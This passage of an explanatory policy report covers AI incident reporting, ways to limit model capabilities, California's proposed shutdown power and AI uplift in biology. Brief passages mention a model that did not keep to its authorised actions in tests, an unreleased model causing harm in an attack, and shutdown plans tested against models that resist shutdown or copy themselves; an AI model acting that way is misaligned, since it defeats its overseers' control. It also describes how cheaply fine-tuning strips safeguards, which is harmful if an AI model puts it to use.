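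An AI board would need the power to demand logs, interview staff and test the model. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would give a government agency the power to obtain information about an incident's cause, so that companies could improve their safety and security procedures. GovAI would extend independent investigation to serious near misses. That would be expensive if "serious" were defined loosely. But a board with its own powers could have examined OpenAI's response to the July attack, which the voluntary inquiry left out.

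Dixon and Frase also want investigators to study how people used the system, including whether they trusted it too much. This could be more informative than another test of the model. If a nurse accepts a wrong recommendation because the last thousand were right, improving the model slightly may increase her trust and make her less likely to notice the next error.

### Sharing lessons without exposing secrets

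The TWA crash shows why a report should reach more than its first recipient. GovAI wants developers to plan repairs, authorities to check that the repairs are made, and the whole industry to receive the lessons. A group of leading developers has already agreed voluntarily to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. How they use the agreement is unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

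Companies object that reports contain trade secrets, but NHTSA's experience shows the danger of taking this objection too far. It has allowed companies to mark the software version and the written account of a crash as confidential, and Tesla has often done so, which leaves the public able to see that a crash happened but not how. Bommasani and colleagues suggest a better test. Facts that competitors already know can be made public with little harm, and more sensitive ones can go to the government alone if it can keep them safe. The order of events will rarely be a valuable secret, though the details of a training method may be.

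Publishing a vulnerability can also help attackers. The usual practice in computer security is to warn those who can fix the flaw and publish the details later, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend much the same for AI. This approach works less well for open-weight models, because nobody can update the copies already downloaded. For those models, a public report might describe the harm and the defences that users should add, but leave out the exact method of attack.

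### A model report

Suppose a hospital uses a fictional program called TriageAid to rank emergency patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The hospital installs a new version on 11 January. Three days later, the program ranks a woman with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as a 4, and she waits more than three hours. The incident report on her case could look like this.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can learn |
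|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Incident with serious harm, plus eight related near misses | Whether this was a single error or part of a pattern |
| System and version | TriageAid 4.2, which the vendor built on an open-weight model | Which other hospitals are at risk, and whether the trouble began with the update |
| Purpose | Suggesting an order of treatment; nurses decide | Whether the hospital used the program as intended |
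| Sequence | 18:10, patient arrives; 18:14, program ranks her 4 and a nurse accepts; 21:50, she collapses; program keeps ranking patients until 9:00 | When someone could have intervened, and what the program did after the first harm |
| Input and output | Blood pressure was blank because of a monitor fault; program treated it as normal | Whether the data, the program or both were at fault |
| Human response | The nurse had 14 patients waiting, and the screen gave no warning of the missing reading | Whether the nurse had a realistic chance to catch the error |
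| Harm | Permanent kidney damage | How severe the harm is, and whether treatment can reverse it |
| Safeguards | An alarm for high fever, which this patient did not have | Which protection failed, and why |
| Cause | Confirmed: version 4.2 reads blanks as normal. Not yet known: why the vendor's tests missed this | Which claims have evidence, and where to look next |
| Exposure | 412 patients ranked since the update, nine of them too low; in the 30 days before it, 4,100 ranked, four too low | How common the error is, and whether it has become more common |
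| Evidence | Logs, hospital settings and a copy of version 4.2, stored where the vendor cannot alter them | Whether an independent expert can reproduce the decision |
| Response | Hospital turned the program off and checked recent patients; vendor warned 11 other hospitals | Whether anyone is still in danger |
| Reporter | Hospital safety officer; the vendor disputes the account of staffing and attaches a reply | Whose account this is, and what it might leave out |
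| Publication | No patient details; technical flaw public once all 12 hospitals have a repaired version | What others may learn, and when |

If the hospital completed only the OECD's seven compulsory fields, it could leave out the date, the version and the vendor. An official would learn that a triage program had harmed a patient but might not connect the harm with the update or find the other 11 hospitals. Governments that adopt the OECD framework should make at least those three fields compulsory for companies, but could leave them optional for patients, who may not know the answers.

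The near misses matter too. Suppose a nurse corrected the first of the eight on 12 January and told nobody. If she had reported it and someone had looked at the logs that evening, the hospital might have turned the program off two days before the woman arrived.

### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Existing forms are weakest on the "exposure" row, which records how much people used a system. Without it, an incident count is very little evidence of how dangerous the system is. TriageAid ranked nine of 412 patients (2.2%) too low after the update, compared with four of 4,100 (0.1%) before it. The error had become more than 20 times as common, but a rise from four errors to nine would hardly have alarmed anyone. Another hospital with three errors among 60 patients would have fewer incidents but a higher rate, at 5%.

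Real reports add another complication, because people don't report everything. The number of reports R is roughly

R = r × E × s,

where r is the true rate of incidents, E is the exposure and s is the share of incidents that people report. If reports double, the system may have become twice as dangerous, people may be using it twice as much, or they may simply be more willing to report.

Denmark illustrates the third possibility. Its airspace handled about 550,000 en route flights a year. If traffic stayed near that level, the increase from 15 reports to 900 took the rate from one report per 37,000 flights to one per 600. Nearly all of that increase must have come from changes in reporting, because Danish aviation plainly did not become 60 times more dangerous in a year.

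The technology a company uses to detect incidents can also affect how many it reports. In the first batch of data under NHTSA's order, covering about ten months, Teslas accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA warned against using the figures to compare companies, because it had no data on how far each company's cars had driven with the systems on. Teslas also transmit crash data automatically, while some other manufacturers might learn of a crash only when a customer complained. A company with better monitoring can therefore look worse than a careless one. The FDA and NASA attach similar warnings to their databases.

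In 2024, Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, cited a count of more than 10,000 AI incidents drawn from news reports. The count shows that failures happen, but not whether AI is becoming safer or more dangerous, because both the use of AI and the press's interest in it have grown.

None of the three proposals would collect enough data on exposure to calculate an incident rate. The OECD form has an optional field for how widely an organisation uses the system, with options from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. These options are too coarse. CSET's list includes "exposed population size" but defines it as the number of people harmed, which is the rate's numerator rather than its denominator. GovAI's recommendations do not mention exposure.

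Regulators would have to choose a suitable unit for each kind of system, such as patients for a triage program or hours of operation for an agent. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies hosting open models could publish download or query counts, which would give at least a rough estimate of E. Insurers could use these figures too, since *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists estimating risks for insurance policies as one purpose of incident data.

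A regulator could estimate s by examining a random sample of a company's logs. If the sample contained 40 reportable failures and the company had reported 10 of them, s would be about a quarter, and the true number of incidents would be about four times the number of reports. The regulator could also ask the company why it hadn't reported the other 30.

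## How can an AI system's capabilities be limited, and who can order it?

Developers can limit an AI system at any stage, from choosing its training data to setting rules for its use. Few of these limits last once a developer releases the model's weights. Developers choose most of the limits and can drop them later. Public authorities have much less control. The European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose models since August 2026, while California is still considering whether to give itself power to shut one down.

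### Where a limit can act

The table lists the main limits in rough order from training to use.

| Limit | How it works | Cost to legitimate users | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capping compute | The developer trains with less computing power | The model is worse at useful work too | Lasts until someone trains the model further |
| Leaving data out | The developer removes dangerous material before training | The model may know less about neighbouring subjects | Lasts longer than later safeguards in most tests, but not indefinitely |
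| Removing knowledge afterwards | Extra training suppresses what the model has learned | Related abilities may suffer | Usually fails quickly |
| Training refusals | The model learns to decline dangerous requests | It declines some harmless ones | Fails quickly and cheaply |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Separate software blocks dangerous requests and answers | It blocks some harmless ones | Fails at once |
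| Tiered access | Only vetted users get certain abilities | Others face delay, paperwork or exclusion | Fails, unless the developer keeps the restricted part |
| Withholding release | The developer keeps the model in-house | Nobody outside can use it | Release ends the limit |
| Banning a use | A law forbids a particular purpose | People lose only that use | Still applies, but is harder to enforce |

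Capping compute is the least selective of these measures, because the same training can improve a model's ability to help with both vaccines and weapons. The compute thresholds in current EU and US laws trigger duties rather than cap compute, so a developer that performs those duties may train as large a model as it likes.

### An experiment in leaving data out

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is attractive for open-weight models because an attacker can't extract knowledge that a model never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long this protection lasts. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. They used unfiltered text for one model and removed documents that might teach dangerous biology for the others.

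A simple program searched every document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". The strictest filter discarded any document with at least two of them, removing about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a second program in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Even with this second program, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

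The researchers then tested the models on a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. In the original test, choosing the longest of the four answers gave the correct one 46% of the time, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer without reading them. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common sense or reading comprehension.

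The researchers then tried to undo the safeguard by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on a smaller set of text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the parameters) and about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text also failed to restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it quickly disabled the safeguards added later. Ordinary companies often fine-tune open models for their own work, so they could remove such a safeguard without meaning to.

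The filtered models did much better when they were given the information at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models used these summaries well, so a model connected to a search engine might make up for much of what it never learned. The researchers note that a person with the same search engine could read the papers directly, which would limit the model's contribution. However, a model might still help someone who could find the papers but not understand them. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, made models worse at using the supplied text, but even filtering and circuit breaking together did not withstand every attack.

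These were small models, without the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and the researchers tested them only with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because an attacker who can run 100 can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle for attackers. Another team had spent more than $200,000 creating the questions and texts that O'Brien and colleagues used.

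Filtering training data also seems to work better on knowledge than on propensities. Other teams removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be abusive.

### What researchers have found since

Later work makes the original result look less durable. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already had suitable text could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing. That supports O'Brien and colleagues' view that the main obstacle is the material rather than the computing.

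Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, and their training data left out viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and about as good at others, and the effect was greater in larger models. But training on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. This cost more for larger models, though never more than about $80, which would deter hardly anyone.

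Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that filtering made the *Deep Ignorance* models resistant at all. They attacked the published models, and their results varied greatly with the setup. The filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the attack's training questions in one setup and 69.3% in another, close to the unfiltered model's 68.9%. They also argue mathematically that removing information from a model does not guarantee that it will relearn the information slowly.

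The experiment shows that the 10,000-step figure applies to particular attacks and isn't a guaranteed minimum. It doesn't show that filtering is useless, because its attacks were much shorter than the original ones and each was repeated only three times.

More precise filtering might do less harm to legitimate users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing only the dangerous fragments. Models trained with only the fragments removed were easier to train afterwards to refuse dangerous requests. Models trained with whole documents removed were poor at distinguishing dangerous requests from ordinary ones and refused ordinary ones too.

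### Limits on a finished model

Removing knowledge after training, or "unlearning", would be cheaper than retraining a model from scratch on less data, but it tends to hide dangerous knowledge rather than erase it, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Scharre estimates that removing refusal training would cost a few hundred dollars, which suggests that it is no more durable than unlearning.

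Filters are stronger if the model stays on the developer's servers, where users cannot switch them off and the developer can update them when someone finds a weakness. O'Brien and colleagues expect filters to stop many attacks but not all. Stricter settings would stop more attacks but would also block more students and researchers with innocent questions.

Tiered access can reduce that drawback. A developer could leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data, store it in a separate database and give only trusted researchers access. Another method concentrates the sensitive knowledge in one part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before publishing the weights. Researchers have demonstrated this method only on small models.

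Withholding a model from release prevents customers from misusing it, but the model itself can still cause harm, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did in the Hugging Face attack.

Banning a particular use of an AI system does not remove the underlying capability. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Psychologists may still study the same technology, so the ban does little to hinder legitimate users. But enforcement depends on authorities finding out what employers do, and the ban would not stop someone already willing to break the law.

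### Developers' own thresholds

The largest developers decide which limits a model needs by testing whether it has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, for instance by helping a novice create a known biological threat, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented routes. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical.

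Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could help make novel weapons that could do far more damage. At CB-1, Anthropic adds filters against dangerous requests and strengthens its protection of the model's weights from theft. Crossing CB-2 would call for stronger protections, since the likely attackers have more skill and money.

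Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied safeguards before they were sure that a model needed them. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model gave novices significant help, as O'Brien and colleagues recount. Later that year, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. This approach is sensible because tests can easily underestimate what a model can do.

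A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and two days later the company began releasing it. OpenAI reserved the model's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers and gave other customers a more limited version.

The thresholds also leave much to the company's judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concluded that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. That conclusion may well be correct, but Anthropic also stood to profit from the model.

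### How voluntary limits change

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in front, but a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead gives little protection in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners. OpenAI's 2025 framework likewise lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

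Companies can also become more cautious without a legal order. In late September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up revenue by waiting, so the decision is evidence that voluntary limits can work. It is weaker evidence that they will last, because OpenAI can reverse the decision at any time.

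California's SB 53 makes such changes more visible but does not prevent them. If a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Until then, the state can penalise the developer for breaking the old framework, but afterwards the state can enforce only the new one, even if it is weaker.

### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

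Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require measures against a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Although these are worded as requests, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

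The Commission may begin with a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, which fixes the main weakness of a voluntary promise. An evaluation followed by a dialogue is better suited to a lasting problem, such as a filter that regularly fails, than to an emergency, such as an agent that is breaking into hospital computer systems.

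The power also covers only the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere. No order could recall weights that the developer had already published.

### California's proposed shutdown order

The state report of November 2026, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes an emergency power to order an immediate halt to a model. According to UA.News, officials could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer would be responsible first for containing the danger, and the state would step in only if the developer refused or was unable to act.

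An order would take effect immediately and remain in force while a court reviewed it, unless the developer persuaded the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. For example, if a company's agents were attacking outside networks, cutting off the agents' internet access might be enough, and the same model could keep answering doctors' questions. Officials would lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

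Each company would need a shutdown plan so that it could carry out an order, and an independent evaluator would check the plan. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the plan would involve cloud providers and cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. The tests would include the possibility that a model resists shutdown or copies itself to other servers. According to the state report, models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to switch off. An order would therefore work better against models the developer still controls than against open-weight ones.

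CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the "kill switch" requirement in the vetoed SB 1047. The proposal goes further because it would let the state decide when to use the switch.

### Likely constitutional objections

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours who supports the plan, expects companies to challenge it in court over due process, California's reach beyond its borders and free speech.

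The due process objection is that a company could lose the use of its model before a judge had heard its side. American courts have accepted such emergency orders in other industries. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a federal power to stop dangerous mining immediately, partly because the operators could get a prompt hearing afterwards. California's law would be easier to defend in court if it set a short deadline for judicial review and defined the evidence officials need to issue an order.

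The state's reach beyond its borders could be harder to defend. In 2023, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though most of the farms were in other states. That law governed sales inside California, whereas a shutdown order could cut off a hospital in Texas from a model. A federal power would avoid this problem. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". A system can be capable of harm without posing an imminent threat, so the federal power could apply to many more models.

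Developers could argue that free speech protections cover code and a model's answers. An order to stop an agent from attacking computers seems easier to defend than one that stops a model from discussing a subject. In a related case, Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to suspend the law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that the state has asked an appeals court to uphold that decision. The case could affect California's other proposals for mandatory disclosure, but it won't settle whether the state may shut down a model.

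### A cap on AI-run research

The November report also recommends limiting AI systems that do AI research, because of the risk of recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Every quarter, developers would report how they divide their computing power, including the share they use for automated AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

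Capping the share of a developer's chips used for AI-run research would not limit the total amount of that research. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 30,000 of them for AI-run research. A 10% cap would cut this to 10,000, but if the developer expanded to 300,000 chips, it could use 30,000 again. Better algorithms would also let it do more research on each chip. The state could add an absolute limit to deal with the growth in hardware, but it would have to revise that limit as chips improved.

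Defining AI research would be difficult too. A model that plans and runs its own experiments clearly does AI research, but a programming assistant that fixes a researcher's code is a borderline case. Wiblin warns that companies could relabel their work to escape the cap. Evaluators would need to check how the chips were used instead of relying on the company's quarterly summary. A broad definition would be harder to evade but could restrict safety research.

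Neither the shutdown order nor the compute cap is law. Governor-elect Becerra has promised "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters, but he did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report. By default, a law that California passes in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it take effect as soon as the governor signs it, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but almost all of them would need to agree. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

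## What would restricting biological capabilities achieve?

Limits on AI in biology would probably make some misuse harder, but how much harder depends on the kind of system. General models such as Claude and ChatGPT could help people with little training do work that normally takes years to learn. Biological design tools are trained on DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text. A beginner can do little with one, but an expert might use it to design something that nobody could design before. In an interview with Lawfare, a legal news site, Doni Bloomfield of Fordham Law School and a co-author discussed the risks from novices and experts separately.

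The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers lower barriers the more immediate risk. Researchers measure this kind of help as "uplift", or how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with the best other tools available. There is far more evidence on uplift from general models than from design tools, though most of it comes from written tests.

### What a written test can show

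The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio introduced in 2025. It tests whether someone can work out why an experiment went wrong and how to fix it, which people usually learn by working in a lab. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took. Novices using language models scored 28% in a later study, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

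A novice who copied out the model's answers would have scored as well as the model, but the novices scored lower. This suggests that people get less from a model than it can provide, although the novices may have used older models than the ones with the top scores.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test measures knowledge and doesn't show whether anyone could carry out the work from start to finish. Scores are also hard to compare between reports. The Beam report counts 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that need no images, whereas the Hindustan Times gives the total as 322.

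Written questions also leave out much of what makes laboratory work difficult. The question's writer has already noticed the problem and described it clearly, while a novice in a laboratory may not realise that anything is wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, acknowledges that benchmarks built on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. OpenAI's benchmark is more realistic because it uses raw data from 100 routine tasks, but it tests only how well a model interprets an experiment, not whether a person can perform one.

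### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 volunteers recruited around Boston. Most were undergraduates, and all had almost no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models beforehand.

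The volunteers worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
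|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no statistically significant difference to the main outcome. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among the people who attended regularly.

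Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that a novice with language models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 times, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 9%. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose it after seeing the completion rates. But people with models also got further through the work, and a larger share of them than of people without models completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

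### Why the trial does not settle the question

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it does little to rule out that they helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

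In some ways, the trial was easier than a real attack would be. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials and never had to combine the tasks into a single project. But the trial may also have understated the danger, because a determined attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, learn to use the models better and work with a trained partner. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

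One explanation for why the models helped so little is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by watching and practising. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. If a lack of tacit knowledge were the whole problem, better text from a better model would change little.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) identifies another cause, which is that the models often gave the volunteers wrong advice. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND found this by reanalysing the volunteers' conversations with the models. Models from 2026 were more accurate. This makes the trial less reassuring, because at least part of the barrier was a fault that developers are fixing. However, the reanalysis compared the models' advice and did not measure what novices achieved by following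 it.

Automation could also lower the practical barrier. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a project in which OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

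*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that, even before the trial began, models could guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The paper's examples show what a model can explain, while the trial shows how much ordinary people managed to do with such explanations. The two findings are compatible if models mainly help people who already know enough to recognise a bad answer.

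In June 2026, Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A team with trained staff and money can check a model's advice and try again, which the volunteers in Boston mostly could not. The statement is Anthropic's own judgement and much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but no trial of novices could contradict it, because it is about well-resourced attackers.

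Even a perfect safeguard can only remove the help a model would otherwise give. For the average novice in 2025, that help was probably modest, so blocking it would have prevented little. The case for filters on newer models is that they give better advice, that some users are more skilled than the average novice, and that the possible harm is large. These reasons seem enough to justify blocking a narrow set of dangerous requests as a precaution, but they do not justify making a model useless for biology in general.

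### Design tools and the laws that miss them

A design tool might predict how a change to a protein affects its shape, or propose a DNA sequence with a desired function. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe says such tools could speed up drug and vaccine development but could also help someone develop new pathogens. She treats them as a different kind of threat from language models.

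In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published an index of the most advanced AI biological tools. They rated 13 of 57 "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Eight of the 13 were fully open source. By another count, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The index rates a tool's potential for misuse, not whether anyone has misused it. Restricting access would come too late for most of the Red tools, because people can already download them.

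It is uncertain how much an expert could do with these tools. The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that biological AI models were still limited in predicting how pathogens cause disease. This conclusion can quickly become outdated, which is a reason to repeat the assessment regularly.

The compute thresholds in current laws miss even very large design tools. Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, has 40 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The usual rule of thumb gives

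6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations.

That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and about a fiftieth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Only the Biden order's lapsed threshold for biological models, 10^23, was low enough to cover it.

The line between design tools and general models is also blurring. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that plan work and operate specialised biological tools themselves. If an agent can run a design tool competently, its user needs less expertise. A regulator that tested the agent and the tool separately could miss what they can do together.

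### What Evo 2's makers left out

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed the AI model Evo 2 with several universities and described it in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Nature, 2026). The developers published the model's weights, code and training data, as Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* explains. Before training, they removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi.

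The exclusion had the intended effect. According to ScienceBlog, Evo 2 performs poorly on the excluded viruses and does no better than chance on some tasks. As a result, people with legitimate reasons to study those viruses, such as vaccine developers, cannot rely on the model for them. Neither can plant scientists studying crop diseases, even though the stated purpose was to keep the model from designing viruses that infect people.

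Much useful work remained possible. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments. Only about 5.6% of the designs they tested worked, so even an expert with a capable model still has a lot of laboratory work to do. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* adds that making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is slow and expensive.

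*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* warns that the effect of excluding the data may not last, because anyone can retrain the published model. *Deep Ignorance* and later experiments raised the same doubt about language models. Leaving the data out still seems worthwhile for an open tool, since it stops casual misuse with little loss to most users, but a government should not count on it to stop a skilled team.

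### Graded access to new data

If attackers can restore missing knowledge by adding the right data, controlling that data matters more. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, Science, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five "biosecurity data levels", from 0 to 4. The idea draws on the biosafety levels that determine which precautions a laboratory must take, and on rules for protecting genetic privacy.

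Each dataset's level would depend on how much it could contribute to a dangerous ability in an AI model, and access controls would become stricter as the level rose. This system is more precise than a list of dangerous organisms, because two datasets on the same virus can differ greatly in what a model learns from them. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to predict a dataset's effect before any model has trained on it. The proposed tiers are hypotheses that researchers still need to test.

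A paper by some of the same researchers, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), argues that data controls may be among the most effective measures left when computing power and code are easy to obtain. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on the National Academies' report, offers some support, noting that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein structures, so the laboratories that produce new ones could control a bottleneck.

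The proposal, which has no legal force, would apply controls to newly created data, because nobody can recall what is already public. The benefit would therefore grow slowly, and it would be small if existing data were enough to train a dangerous model.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A biological design can't infect anyone while it exists only on a computer. Scientists often turn a design into physical DNA by ordering it from a company, so checking these orders limits the physical step. These checks work whether the customer got help from a filtered model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

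Suppliers check who their customers are and use software to compare each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the purpose, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. Most orders are harmless and go ahead.

The industry developed this system largely on its own. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when researchers showed that they could build a virus chemically. Private groups wrote the first screening software a few years later. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, calls the result "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it may win business from one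 that doesn't. This is why many suppliers want the government to regulate them.

AI companies want the same. In June 2026, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports. The letter, reproduced in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), also asks for compulsory record-keeping. Developers have an interest in a safeguard that somebody else pays for, but screening is still a good safeguard because no measure inside a developer's own model can deal with a rival's model.

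Screening software needs constant maintenance. In October 2025, a study in Science reported a weakness involving proteins redesigned by AI. The study did not show that any of the designs would have been dangerous, and the screening companies had issued fixes by the time it appeared. A certificate for screening software should therefore expire unless the software passes new tests.

### American policy in late 2026

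No US federal law requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders. The government instead attaches conditions to its research funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that scientists with federal life sciences funding had to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework's rules. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.

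The replacement, called NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements:

- Recipients of federal life sciences money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
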